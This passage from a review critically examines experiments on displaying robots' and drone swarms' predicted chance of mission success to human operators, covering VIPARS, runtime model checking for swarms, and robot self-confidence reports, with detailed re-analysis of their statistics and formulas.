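The test of accuracy counted 123 choices, but only 41 people made them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this inflating the units of analysis, because the sample size for conclusions about groups of people is the number of people, not the number of observations. Someone who misunderstands a curve on one mission will probably misunderstand it on the next, so three choices by one person provide less information than three choices by three people.

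The conclusion could depend on how many people made the eight errors. If eight different people made them, five of the nine people in the control group made at least one error, compared with three of the 32 who saw a summary, and Fisher's test, counting people rather than errors, gives p = 0.007. But if two confused participants made all five errors in the control group, the comparison is two of nine against at most three of 32, which gives p = 0.30. The published table contains only group totals, so a reader cannot tell which case is nearer the truth.

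The result for viewing time has the same weakness. The standard deviations were 24 seconds with the number and 41 seconds in the control group. A 25-second gap would not be significant for 19 people with that much variation, so the test must have counted all 95 viewings separately. A test on each person's average time might still have found a difference, since averages vary less than single viewings.

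The findings of no difference are weaker still. O'Brien and Arkin conclude that the type of summary had almost no effect, but each group had only about ten people. With two groups of that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in confidence only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. In *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, Brysbaert (2019) suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology, and calculates that comparisons between separate groups need 100, 200 or more participants to detect it reliably.

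A non-significant result also isn't evidence that two displays work equally well. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that the researcher must first decide which differences are too small to matter, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They do if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the chosen range.

On the 30% mission, 50% of the people shown the number launched, compared with 55% of those shown the symbols. The 90% interval for this difference runs from about 31 percentage points lower with the symbols to 40 points higher. The symbols might have made people much more or much less willing to launch, and the experiment would probably have missed it. If a difference of less than ten points would not matter, a researcher would need roughly 430 people per group to establish that the displays were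 equivalent, even if they really were.

O'Brien and Arkin draw different conclusions from the same kind of result. They count the second hypothesis as confirmed because choices on the uncertain missions did not differ significantly, and the third as rejected because confidence did not differ significantly. It is safer to conclude that the experiment was too small to settle either hypothesis.

Even a large experiment with this design might have found little difference between the summaries, because every participant could open the curves and look up the probabilities behind a symbol such as a question mark. The researchers give this explanation for why specificity had no visible effect here, although *Displaying uncertainty* (Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch, 2005) found that it improved performance in a simulated stock-buying task. The result therefore applies to summaries backed by full results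 and does not support an interface that shows operators only a thumb or a question mark.

It is unclear how well the results apply to trained operators, because the participants were mostly young, had learned to use VIPARS only minutes earlier, and knew that no lives were at stake. The researchers expect training to reduce errors like those in the control group, but they also expect real missions to increase them by adding more criteria to combine. Trained operators might stop confusing the curves but still have trouble combining a larger number of them.

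### The revised layout

In the first design for the VIPARS interface, the operator would see a summary first and open the detailed results only if necessary. O'Brien and Arkin had expected this to save time, but almost everyone with a summary also used the curves heavily. The researchers therefore proposed making the complete results the main display, with a summary beside them as a check. They consider the format of the summary unimportant but slightly prefer the number, because people seemed to want precision.

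The summary would help operators catch mistakes in reading the curves. An operator who expects the mission to succeed after seeing two promising curves would notice a low joint probability beside them and look again. Errors in the model would go undetected, because the number and the curves come from the same calculation. In the 415-second mission that VIPARS badly underrated, a summary beside the curve would have repeated the error.

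The experiment did not test a layout that shows the summary and the curves on one screen. Participants with a summary had to switch between the two. Showing both together would remove the switching and might save the time that the layered design did not. It might also lead operators to read the number and skip the curves.

The experiment also provides no evidence that the full results improved anyone's decisions, because no group saw a summary without the curves. The groups that saw both made fewer errors than the group that saw only the curves. This supports adding a summary to the curves, but doesn't show whether adding curves to a summary helps. The argument for prioritizing the curves relies on how long people looked at them. People may look at a display for a long time because they find it useful, because they find it hard to read, or because a tutorial has just taught them to use it.

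The curves were also of little use in this task, because participants could only launch or defer and could not change the limits. The experiment did not test operators who can renegotiate a deadline, and the revised layout may still be right for them.

A proper test would compare the summary alone, the curves alone, the two-layer design and the side-by-side design. It would need missions with success probabilities above and below a stated threshold, and participants would need to be able to change the limits in at least some of them.

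### Later work

No replication of the experiment or test of the revised layout seems to have been published. In *Formal Performance Guarantees for an Approach to Human in the Loop Robot Missions* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2017), the VIPARS group studied missions in which a person flies a drone to find a target and a ground robot then intercepts it. The researchers measured how well operators flew, either watching the drone directly or using its video feed, and included the operator's skill in the verification model. The predicted chance of success therefore depends on who is flying, but the study doesn't show how that person, or a supervisor, would respond to the prediction.

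*An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning* (2019) reports the closest later experiment with a verification tool. The interface lets people state a mission's goals and constraints for model-checking software without learning temporal logic. People who planned missions with the tool were more accurate than people without it but took longer, and they reported no difference in workload. This fits the earlier finding that a verification aid can improve accuracy without saving time. The experiment only compared having the tool with not having it, so it doesn't show how to display a probability.

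A more recent study bears on what to show beside the summary. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 112 people without robotics expertise information from real evaluations of robots doing household tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator. This included success rates and short descriptions of how the robot had failed. Participants felt better able to judge the robot with each added kind of information. Success rates made the larger difference, but participants also valued the failure descriptions highly.

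That supports O'Brien and Arkin's worry that a single combined figure hides the causes of failure. A curve for each criterion shows whether time or position is the problem, but not that the robot tends to drop what it carries. However, Sheidlower and colleagues mostly measured participants' opinions of the information and the robot rather than how well they chose. No one has yet tested whether placing a description of the likely failure next to the probability would lead to better launch decisions.

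## Experiments with predictions updated during a mission

O'Brien and Arkin's participants saw one result before the mission and could only launch or defer. During a mission, the chance of success keeps changing, and the operator can often improve it by adding resources. British researchers built a system that recalculates this chance throughout a simulated drone mission, then tested whether the predictions helped in an experiment with 180 people.

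### Running the model alongside the swarm

In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues (2023) connected the model checker PRISM to HARIS, a simulator and control screen for drone swarms. The drones carry parcels from a hub to points on a map. For each prediction, HARIS sends a program the position, battery level and current parcel of every drone, and a list of the parcels still waiting. The program turns this data into a Markov chain that starts from the present situation, and PRISM uses the chain to compute the chance of success.

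The model divides the map into seven rings around the hub. Drones cross each ring at a certain rate, their batteries drain through four levels, and they have some chance of failing in each ring, for instance by colliding. Gu and colleagues use the model to compute two probabilities. Task feasibility is the chance that one drone delivers its current parcel, and mission feasibility is the chance that the swarm delivers all of them.

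The model for task feasibility has at most 113 states, so the researchers solved it exactly in advance and stored the answers in a table. Drones in the model succeed or fail independently, so multiplying all their task feasibilities gives the chance that every current delivery succeeds. With ten drones at 0.98 each, the product is 0.82. This product can be low while mission feasibility is high, because if a drone turns back with a weak battery, another drone can deliver its parcel.

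Mission feasibility is much harder to compute because the model must represent all the drones at once. With five parcels to deliver, the model has about 1,100 states for one drone and about 12 billion for five. Exact model checking took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five. Statistical model checking took no more than a second for four drones. In 100 repetitions, its estimates stayed within 2% of the exact result.

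An operator can use a slightly inaccurate answer that arrives in a second, whereas an exact one would arrive after the mission had ended. However, the 2% figure comes from a mission with five nearby parcels and at most four drones, and it can't be checked for larger swarms because no exact answer is available for them. The figure also covers only sampling error, not errors in the model.

A panel beside the map shows two percentages, one for the deliveries under way and one for the whole mission, each coloured on a scale from green for a high chance to red for a low one. Gu and colleagues also proposed graphs for what-if queries about how the chance of success would change if the operator did something different. One plots the chance of completing 35 deliveries against time for swarms of four, five (the current number) and six drones, each with recharging on and off. Another shows how replacing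 ordinary drones with faster ones would affect the chance of success and the number of recharges. The researchers did not test the display or the graphs with operators, and they left open whether operators need the percentages or could manage with the colours alone.

### Turning the probability into a time

Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, adapted the system for an experiment. They thought participants might find a probability difficult to interpret, so they showed an estimated completion time instead. The software finds the T at which the probability of delivering everything within the next T seconds reaches 0.99, then adds T to the time already elapsed. An estimate of 5:40 therefore means that, according to the model, the mission has a 99% chance of finishing by then.

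The estimate appeared in a circle that was green if the estimate was well inside the six-minute limit, yellow if it was close to the limit and red if it was over the limit. What-if results, previously shown in graphs, now appeared on the two buttons for adding and removing a drone. The software reran the model in the background with one more drone and with one fewer, and each button showed how many seconds the change was predicted to gain or lose and what it would cost.

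The researchers also removed random drone failures from the model, to spare participants the stress of losing drones unexpectedly. They made travel times less variable because an ordinary continuous-time Markov chain gives every step an exponentially distributed duration, and the simulated drones did not behave that way. Splitting each step into four shorter ones with the same average total duration halves the standard deviation and cuts the chance that the whole step takes more than twice its average time from about 14% to 4%. This matters for a 0.99 estimate, which depends on the slowest simulated runs.

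### The three experiments

Each experiment had 60 participants and compared two displays. Participants flew one mission with each display, and half of them used the displays in the reverse order. The task was to make 40 deliveries within six minutes and a budget of £2,000, using three to ten drones. The running cost per second rose with the square of the number of drones, so adding many drones late was more expensive than keeping about seven throughout.

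Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) had already reported the first experiment, which compared the real prediction with no prediction, in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*. They noted that it could not show how much the benefit depended on the prediction's accuracy. A new display may also help people simply because they believe in it, as a placebo does. They therefore added a random prediction to the two later experiments. It looked the same as the real one but did not come from a model. It was the time elapsed plus a random number between 200 and 400 seconds.

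| Comparison | Display | Finished within six minutes (of 60) | Finished in time and within 10% of budget | Average time | Average number of drones | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and real | No prediction | 29 | 19 | 329 s | 5.79 | £52.85 |
| | Real prediction | 46 | 35 | 314 s | 6.10 | £52.83 |
| None and random | No prediction | 25 | 19 | 333 s | 5.57 | £51.46 |
| | Random prediction | 46 | 25 | 302 s | 6.45 | £54.40 |
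| Real and random | Real prediction | 46 | 30 | 313 s | 6.29 | £53.51 |
| | Random prediction | 49 | 26 | 297 s | 6.68 | £55.47 |

The real prediction raised the number of participants who finished on time from 29 to 46. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because a standard test for paired outcomes would give p of about 0.02 even if individual participants' results overlapped in the least favourable way the totals allow. The cost per delivery hardly changed.

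Across all three experiments, only 24 of the 360 missions finished on time for £2,000 or less. Abioye and colleagues concluded that the budget was too strict, so they also counted missions that finished on time and cost between £1,800 and £2,200. The real prediction raised this count from 19 to 35.

People without a prediction started with fewer drones and ended with more, and the researchers suggest that many noticed too late that they would miss the limit. The order of the deliveries may have contributed, because free drones went to the closest parcels first and the early deliveries were therefore the quickest. Someone who saw half the parcels delivered after three minutes might have expected to finish in six, although the remaining deliveries would take longer. The model takes the remaining distances into account.

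### What the random prediction shows

With the random prediction, the number of people who finished on time rose from 25 to 46, a gain at least as large as with the real prediction. In the direct comparison, 49 people finished with the random prediction and 46 with the real one. The researchers had expected that people who trusted the random prediction would add unnecessary drones or remove ones they needed, and would probably fail.

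However, the random prediction added £2.94 to the cost of each delivery compared with no prediction. Although 21 more people finished on time, only six more did so within 10% of the budget. In the direct comparison, people with the real prediction used fewer drones than those with the random one (6.29 against 6.68) and spent £1.96 less per delivery. This suggests that much of the gain in speed came from having any prediction, while an accurate one saved resources.

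"Any prediction" is probably too broad, because the random one was biased towards warnings. At the start of the mission, one random estimate in five fell beyond the six-minute limit. After a minute, half of them did. From two minutes and 40 seconds onwards, participants saw a warning however many drones they had, because the random estimate added at least 200 seconds to the elapsed time and so always reached the limit. People tend to use too few drones in this task, so a constant warning helps by pushing them to add more. A random estimate that usually showed an early finish might have made them remove drones and fail.

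A fairer control would replay the estimates recorded during another participant's mission. These would look realistic and include both good and bad news, but would be unrelated to the current participant's actions. If this display also raised the number of people who finished, the likely explanation would be the mere presence of a prediction.

The evidence that accuracy saves resources is also weaker than the two significant results suggest. The p-values were 0.034 for cost and 0.049 for the number of drones, but the researchers tested four measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. Neither result would be significant under a Bonferroni correction, which requires p to be below 0.0125. However, the printed statistics match a test that treats each person's two missions as if different people had flown them. A paired test, which compares each person's two missions with each other,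 would probably be more sensitive. Other researchers could run one, since the data are public in *Research Data for Paper* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025).

The counts in the direct comparison don't show which display was better. Three more people finished with the random prediction, and four more finished near the budget with the real one. Differences this small could not be statistically significant, whatever the individual results were. The counts also don't establish that the displays were equally good, because the 90% interval for the difference in the share who finished on time, calculated without accounting for the pairing, runs from 17 percentage points worse with the real prediction to 7 points better.

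The saving of £1.96 per delivery comes to about £78 for a full mission, or 3.5% of the cost. An operator delivering urgent medicine would pay that for a slightly better chance of finishing, but if another team needs the drones, the accurate prediction is worth more than the £78 it saves. Abioye and colleagues do not report telling participants how much extra spending would be justified to avoid a late delivery, so the experiments cannot show which display led to better decisions overall.

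### Other differences between the conditions

Only the two prediction displays showed how much adding or removing a drone would cost, as Abioye and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the improvement over no prediction could therefore come from the cost figures, which people could use even if they ignored the estimated time. The comparison between the real and random predictions doesn't have this problem, because both displays included the cost. The tutorial may also have influenced the results, because it taught everyone to use the display with the real prediction, so people in the missions without a prediction lacked a tool they had just practised with.

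Removing drone failures made the missions more predictable, which probably made accurate predictions less useful. With no drones lost, an attentive person could judge progress from the clock and the number of parcels left. The researchers expect accurate predictions to help more in complex and dangerous missions, where operators cannot work out the situation themselves. This is plausible, but those missions are also harder to model. For example, when a drone loses contact with the hub, the software has incomplete information even about the swarm's current state.

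The researchers recruited participants online. Although 31% said they were familiar with drones or swarm robotics, only 3% had first-hand experience. Experienced operators might notice earlier that a mission was falling behind, which would reduce the benefit of a warning. They might also recognise a bad prediction sooner.

It is unclear how much the participants trusted either prediction. They answered questionnaires on trust and acceptance, but Abioye and colleagues did not analyse the answers because Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, was below 0.7. In the experiment with the random prediction and no prediction, five of the 20 people who left comments complained about the accuracy of the estimate, compared with one of 20 in the first experiment. Most participants left no comment, so these comments are weak evidence about the whole group.

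The recorded actions could reveal more than the questionnaires. An analyst could check whether people added drones after a late estimate, and whether they stopped responding to the random estimate as the mission went on. This would come closer to measuring appropriate reliance, which means following a prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

### Did the predictions add to the workload?

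Abioye and colleagues conclude that the real prediction improved performance without increasing the operators' workload. In the first experiment, participants rated their workload at 4.77 on average with the prediction and 4.74 without it. The researchers ran equivalence tests in all three experiments, treating differences under half a point as unimportant.

The results printed in the accepted manuscript cannot be right. A confidence interval for a difference between averages has to contain the observed difference, but none of the intervals for the three experiments does, whichever display's average is subtracted from the other's. In the first experiment, for example, the observed difference is 0.03 and the interval runs from −0.32 to −0.281. One of the other two intervals also has its lower limit above its upper limit.

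*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the formulas for repeating the calculation from the averages and standard deviations. Equivalence again requires the whole 90% interval to fall within the margin.

| Comparison | Observed difference | Recalculated 90% interval | Inside ±0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prediction minus none | 0.03 | −0.43 to 0.49 | Yes, narrowly |
| Random prediction minus none | 0.25 | −0.22 to 0.72 | No |
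| Real prediction minus random | 0.19 | −0.30 to 0.68 | No |

The main conclusion therefore still holds, but the other two claims of equivalence do not. These intervals don't account for the same people having rated both displays, and accounting for it would normally make them narrower. The random prediction and no prediction would then count as equivalent if the correlation between people's two ratings were about 0.73 or higher, and the two predictions would count as equivalent if it were about 0.62 or higher. These correlations can be calculated from the published data.

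The half-point margin also lacks a clear basis. Abioye and colleagues cite *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a general tutorial on choosing such margins and testing against them. It does not establish how large a change in workload matters to a drone operator.

The effect on usability is less certain than the effect on workload because the researchers ran no equivalence test for it. On a standard 100-point usability scale, participants in the first experiment rated the display 70.75 with the real prediction and 74.38 without it. The difference was not significant, but the 90% interval, which again ignores the pairing, runs from almost 9 points worse with the prediction to about 1 point better, so the extra information may have made the display somewhat harder to use.

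### What a 0.99 completion time hides

A completion time has practical advantages over a probability. It uses the same unit as the mission limit, so a novice can compare the two at a glance. It also shows how much time the swarm has to spare. If the chance of finishing within six minutes is already above 0.99, a probability display looks almost the same whether the swarm has 10 or 90 seconds to spare, but the operator needs to know the difference before removing a drone.

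The disadvantage is greatest when the estimate exceeds the limit. Suppose the display shows 6:30 in red. If the finishing time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the average finish is about 5:43 and the chance of meeting the six-minute limit is 0.80. If the standard deviation is 10 seconds, the average is about 6:07 and the chance is 0.25. The display is the same in both cases, but many operators would accept the first risk and not the second.

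The what-if figures on the buttons have the same limitation. Suppose adding a drone made the estimate 30 seconds earlier, moving it from 6:30 to 6:00, without changing the spread. The chance of finishing on time would rise to 0.99 in both cases, a gain of 19 percentage points in one and 74 in the other. The button would show 30 seconds in both cases, but the operator needs the gain in probability to decide whether to add the drone.

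The colours also set a decision threshold. The circle turns red when the estimate passes six minutes, because the chance of meeting the limit has then fallen below 0.99. For a choice between continuing and a neutral alternative, that threshold is right only if failure is 99 times as bad as success is good. If failure is less bad than that, operators would get warnings about missions they should let continue, and might add drones they do not need.

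The label "estimated completion time" may also mislead. Most people would probably read it as the time the mission is likely to finish, but under this definition 99 missions in 100 finish by then. In the example with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the typical mission ends 47 seconds before the estimate. Someone who noticed this might conclude that the prediction was inaccurate, even though it was working as designed.

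Some missions have no 0.99 completion time because their probability of completion never gets that high. In the worked example, the robot's probability never exceeds 0.77. The problem did not arise in these experiments because the researchers had removed drone failures. If a real swarm could lose enough drones to end the mission, the software might have no time to display and would then have to show a lower percentage or report the probability directly.

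It is also unclear whether the estimate was well calibrated. In each of the two experiments that used the real prediction, 14 of the 60 participants missed the six-minute limit. If all participants had kept the estimate within the limit and the model had been well calibrated, the expected number of failures would have been less than one. Some participants may have accepted a late estimate to save money, or the estimate may have been too optimistic. Abioye and colleagues assumed that the predictions were accurate and did not report how often missions finished by the predicted time. A fair check would use only predictions made after a participant's last change to the swarm, since adding or removing a drone makes earlier predictions obsolete.

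The researchers suggest that future displays show a confidence level beside the time, either in words or as a percentage. However, an operator could easily read "3:16, confidence 75%" as a 75% chance of finishing by 3:16, when the chance calculated from the model is 99%. The label would have to make clear that the added percentage describes confidence in the model.

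## Experiments in which robots report their own chance of success

The swarm predictions came from a model checker running beside the simulator. A robot can also estimate its own chance of success, which researchers call self-assessment, using the software that already plans its actions. More than 500 people have taken part in experiments with self-assessments or with success records from real robots. Many of them had to decide, as an operator would, whether to send the robot or hold it back, or whether to let it drive or take over.

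### From simulated runs to a phrase

Much of this work uses Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework from the University of Colorado Boulder. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) divide self-assessment into five factors: how well the robot's version of the task matches what the user wants, how well its model matches the world, how good its planning software is, whether the plan will achieve enough (outcome assessment), and how the robot has done on similar tasks. Researchers have tested outcome assessment the most.

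Outcome assessment starts from rewards, the points that a designer attaches to events such as reaching the goal or hitting an obstacle. The calculation has four steps:

1. The robot simulates the task many times and adds up the reward in each run.
2. The user sets the lowest acceptable total.
3. The software averages the amounts by which runs exceed that total, counting every other run as zero. Call this average A. It averages the shortfalls in the same way to get B.
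4. The score is (A − B) / (A + B). It is −1 if every run falls short and 1 if every run does better than required.

The robot in the worked example gains 100 for success and loses 250 for failure, and its acceptable total is 0. At a success probability of 0.75, A is 75 and B is 62.5, so the score is 0.09. At 0.70, the score is −0.03. A − B is the average result minus the acceptable total, so the score is positive exactly when launching is better than deferring. This holds only if the rewards reflect the operator's stakes and the acceptable total equals the value of deferring.

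In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) showed the operator one of five phrases instead of the score, in sentences such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

| Phrase | Score | Success probability in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | −1 to −0.75 | Below 0.26 |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0.26 to 0.60 |
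| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Very good | 0.75 to 1 | Above 0.95 |

Both 0.70 and 0.75 are reported as "fair", so the phrase has the same defect as O'Brien and Arkin's question mark. Participants were told that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, which is also wrong unless gains and losses are the same size. In the worked example, a score of 0 means a 71% chance of success. People also attach different probabilities to words like "good".

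Very different missions can get the same score. A mission with a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 330 scores 0.5, which is "good", and so does a mission with a 10% chance of gaining 270 and a 90% chance of losing 10. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they recommend a version of the score that ignores the size of gains and losses and equals twice the success probability minus 1. With that version, the robot would report "good" confidence at 0.70, although deferring is better.

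The formula that Conlon and colleagues print for the score cannot have produced their phrases. It is 2/(1 + e^r) − 1, where r is the ratio of A to B. If both averages are positive amounts, the worst robot scores 0 and the best scores −1. If the shortfalls stay negative, as in the paper's definition of the ratio, scores run from 0 to 1 and no robot could report "bad". Israelsen and colleagues' version has a minus sign and a logarithm in the exponent, 2/(1 + e^(−log r)) − 1, which simplifies to the formula in step 4. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), an earlier summary, confirms the direction, with −1 for a robot whose every run falls short.

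*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a later paper on updating the reports, restores the minus sign but omits the logarithm. Under the printed formula, no score could fall below the midpoint of the scale, yet the robot in that paper reported "very bad confidence". The mistakes are therefore probably in the printed formulas, not the software.

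### A weaker guarantee than verification

Outcome assessment closely resembles statistical model checking, since both summarise many simulated runs of a model. But the self-assessment studies used a preset number of runs, instead of deriving it from a chosen margin of error, and reported no margin. Conlon's team used 100 simulations per task in 2022 and 10 in the later work. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error for a success probability is about 14 percentage points with 100 runs and 43 with 10.

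With 10 runs, the score can greatly overstate confidence. If all 10 succeed, B is 0 and the robot reports "very good" confidence. But that result is consistent with a true success probability as low as 0.69, the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. In the worked example, an operator should not launch at 0.69.

The robot also usually checks its plan against the same model that produced it. If the map lacks a crater, the planner may steer the robot through it, and every simulated run will then cross that spot safely. A separate verification model might not contain the same error. Simulation also tests only the plan the robot intends to follow, whereas exact model checking can cover every permitted choice.

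Self-assessment can use a detailed simulator or a neural network that a model checker could not analyse. Israelsen and colleagues object that formal methods need strong assumptions about the task and the robot's design, and they leave the relation between the two approaches to future work. The approaches could easily be combined in one respect, since a robot that succeeded in 75 of 100 simulations could report a 75% chance of success with an interval from 65% to 83%.

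Unlike a success probability alone, the framework also shows whether a low score comes from a hard task or from planning software that is too weak for it. In simulations of a delivery truck avoiding pursuers, Israelsen and colleagues found that planners looking six to ten moves ahead did about equally well on a road network with 13 junctions. On a network with 45 junctions, planners looking seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one looking 25 moves ahead. An operator who knew that the planner was causing the low score could give it more computing time before cancelling the mission.

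### Reports before and during a drive

The largest experiment with human supervisors, summarised by Israelsen and Ahmed, also used the delivery truck. The 255 participants decided whether to dispatch the truck on each of 40 tasks. Reports on the likely outcome, the quality of the planner or both had a strong positive effect on the total score. Trust rose less, and decision time hardly changed. O'Brien and Arkin, whose participants faced the same kind of decision, also found that choices improved but did not become faster.

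Conlon and colleagues gave 155 people recruited online a more flexible task, in which they had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. Participants could drive the robot, let it drive itself, switch between the two at any time or abort. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the squares it had already explored, so a report based on the whole route gave participants information they could not get from the map.

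Every participant did some tasks without reports. For the other tasks, some participants received informed reports, which the software calculated from simulations, and the rest received phrases chosen at random. The researchers also had some robots follow their plan and others make a random move about half the time. The researchers' description suggests that the simulations behind the informed reports always assumed the robot would follow its plan. If so, the reports overstated the chance of success for the erratic robots, whose supervisors most needed a warning.

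Participants started each task with 5 points towards a bonus. They lost 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Letting the robot drive therefore gave a higher expected score than aborting at once if its chance of success was above 40%. The robot's phrases were based on different rewards: 100 for the goal, −100 for a crater and −1 per move. If a success takes 30 moves and a crater ends a run after 15, the report changes from "fair" to "bad" when the probability of success falls below about 50%. Between 40% and 50%, the robot would report "bad" confidence even though letting it drive was better for the participant's expected score than aborting.

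#### Fewer failures, more aborted tasks

Tasks failed less often with informed reports than with none, and participants aborted more often. The difference in outcomes was significant, with a chi-squared statistic of 19.813 for 904 tasks. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V, a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, of 0.22. But for two conditions and three outcomes, V is the square root of the statistic divided by the number of observations, which gives √(19.813/904) = 0.15, an effect researchers usually call small. The same calculation for the quality of the robot's driving gives 0.36, close to the printed 0.35, so driving quality affected outcomes much more than the reports did.

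As in O'Brien and Arkin's analysis, the test counts each task separately, although each person did several. The result would still be significant if a correction for this divided the test statistic by three, so the counting probably doesn't explain it. But the test compares successes, failures and aborted tasks all at once, so it doesn't show that more robots reached the goal. Under the bonus rules, aborting a task adds 2 points if the robot would have failed and subtracts 3 if it would have succeeded on its own. Extra aborts would therefore raise the average bonus only if more than 60% of those tasks would otherwise have failed.

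The researchers left the random reports out of this test, so it cannot show how much of the reduction in failures depends on the reports' accuracy. That comparison matters because random predictions also helped people finish on time in the swarm experiments.

#### Following the report

To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues subtracted the participant's moves from the robot's and divided by the total. A task with 24 robot moves and 6 human moves scores 0.6. Participants drove more themselves when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than when it reported "good" or "very good". They tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate. This shows that people used the reports, but to rely on the robot appropriately they would also have to discount the random ones.

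The informed reports apparently never included "fair", judging from their statistical test, which has the degrees of freedom for four phrases, and the comparisons, which name the other four. If the tasks were all relatively clear-cut, the experiment provides little evidence about decisions near the threshold, where an operator most needs help.

Participants reported slightly more trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) and reliability (p = 0.25) when its reports were informed, but neither difference was significant, even with one-tailed tests. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a related conference paper, nevertheless lists increased trust among its results. Better driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. The researchers suggest that participants may have rated the robot's driving and ignored its reporting. Higher trust is the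 wrong target for a display that sometimes has to warn people against using the robot, because a correct report of "very bad" confidence should lower trust in the robot for that task.

### Updating a report when conditions change

A report made before a mission becomes outdated if the terrain changes. Repeating the simulations every second would take too much computing, so Conlon and colleagues made the robot check whether events still match its predictions and repeat the full assessment only when they do not. They call this method event-triggered outcome assessment.

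The initial simulations predict a distribution of positions for every moment of the drive. Each second, the software calculates the probability of a position less likely than the observed one. If this probability falls below a threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its present position, with any newly detected obstacles added to the model, and issues a new report. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the robot should have travelled 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The probability is 0.32 if it has travelled 9 metres and 0.046 if it has travelled 8, so only the 8-metre result would trigger new simulations.

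In 20 simulated drives per condition, the index averaged 0.88 when the model was accurate, 0.16 when the robot met an unexpected area that slowed it and disturbed its movement, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked its path. On a physical robot, the averages were 0.91 with an accurate model, 0.60 with unexpected sandbags and 0.26 with a box in the way. The method can therefore detect a mismatch, though less clearly on the physical robot. A well-calibrated prediction would give an average of 0.5 or lower, so values near 0.9 mean that the simulations predicted more variation than occurred. This prevents false alarms but could hide small problems.

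Raising the threshold made the reports more accurate but increased computing time. A check took 0.003 seconds and a reassessment took 46 seconds, in a task that allowed 60 seconds of driving. The researchers excluded computing time from the limit, but in real use an operator would have to stop the robot during a reassessment or let it continue for most of a minute under an outdated report. Accuracy here means agreement with the score that the same model would have given if the robot had reassessed itself at every step. The experiment therefore measured how current the reports were and did not test whether robots that reported high confidence usually succeeded.

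In an earlier test that did measure results, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023, *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*) had a simulated robot choose among three delivery points on a map with craters and dust. When the obstacles did not move, one assessment at the start worked as well as event-triggered updates, and both beat a random choice over 100 deliveries. When the obstacles moved early in the task, the updates led to more deliveries than the single assessment. Confidence also rose after the researchers removed obstacles, so an operator can use the method to see that a mission has become easier. But the robot acted on its own scores, so no person took part in the test.

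The only supervisor in the later work was its first author, who ran 10 demonstrations with the physical robot. Each time a box blocked the path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor drove it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. The screen had separate readings for the task's outlook and the match between model and observations, a practical way to distinguish mission success probability from model confidence. It is still unknown whether operators who did not design the display would understand the distinction.

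The demonstration also relied on a camera that recognised a marked box and added it to the model. A robot that slips on ground it cannot sense will detect that it is behind schedule, but its new simulations will use normal ground ahead and may again overestimate its chance of success. When a surprise has no identified cause, the display should show that the model no longer fits, even if the new score is high.

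### How often a robot fails, and how

A self-assessment score combines all possible failures into one value. Sheidlower and colleagues studied how people use separate pieces of information about a robot's successes and failures. They recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the other 101 a set of 16 household tasks from three published robot evaluations. For each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its estimate of the most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure that had occurred on a similar task. They rated the robot's chance of success and then watched a video of it succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to the task's real success rate.

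The failure descriptions show why a success rate is not enough. The robot moved a banana from a stove to a sink in four of five trials, and it did equally well with a pot. When it failed, it left the banana where it was, but it pushed the pot around on the stove and towards the edge. To apply the decision threshold, the operator can take p from the rate and use the description to help judge L. If success is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, the threshold is 0.09 for a harmless failure with L = 1 and 0.90 for a breakage with L = 90, so an 80% success rate is high enough only in the first case.

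A description of a possible failure can also tell the operator what to watch for, so that someone is ready to catch a vase or move a pan. Participants wanted more information of this kind. In answer to an open question, 23 mentioned failure rates or what a failure could damage, 7 wanted to know how bad a failure could be, and 5 asked how well the robot recovers. The study described only the most likely failure, but a rarer one may matter more to the decision if it is much worse.

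Sheidlower and colleagues repeated the usefulness ratings with 14 people who watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. Most again found all four kinds of information useful. Their concerns were more concrete. One imagined a can damaging a ceramic tile floor, and others asked how much space the robot would take up. The study found no significant difference in usefulness between the four kinds, but the sample was very small.

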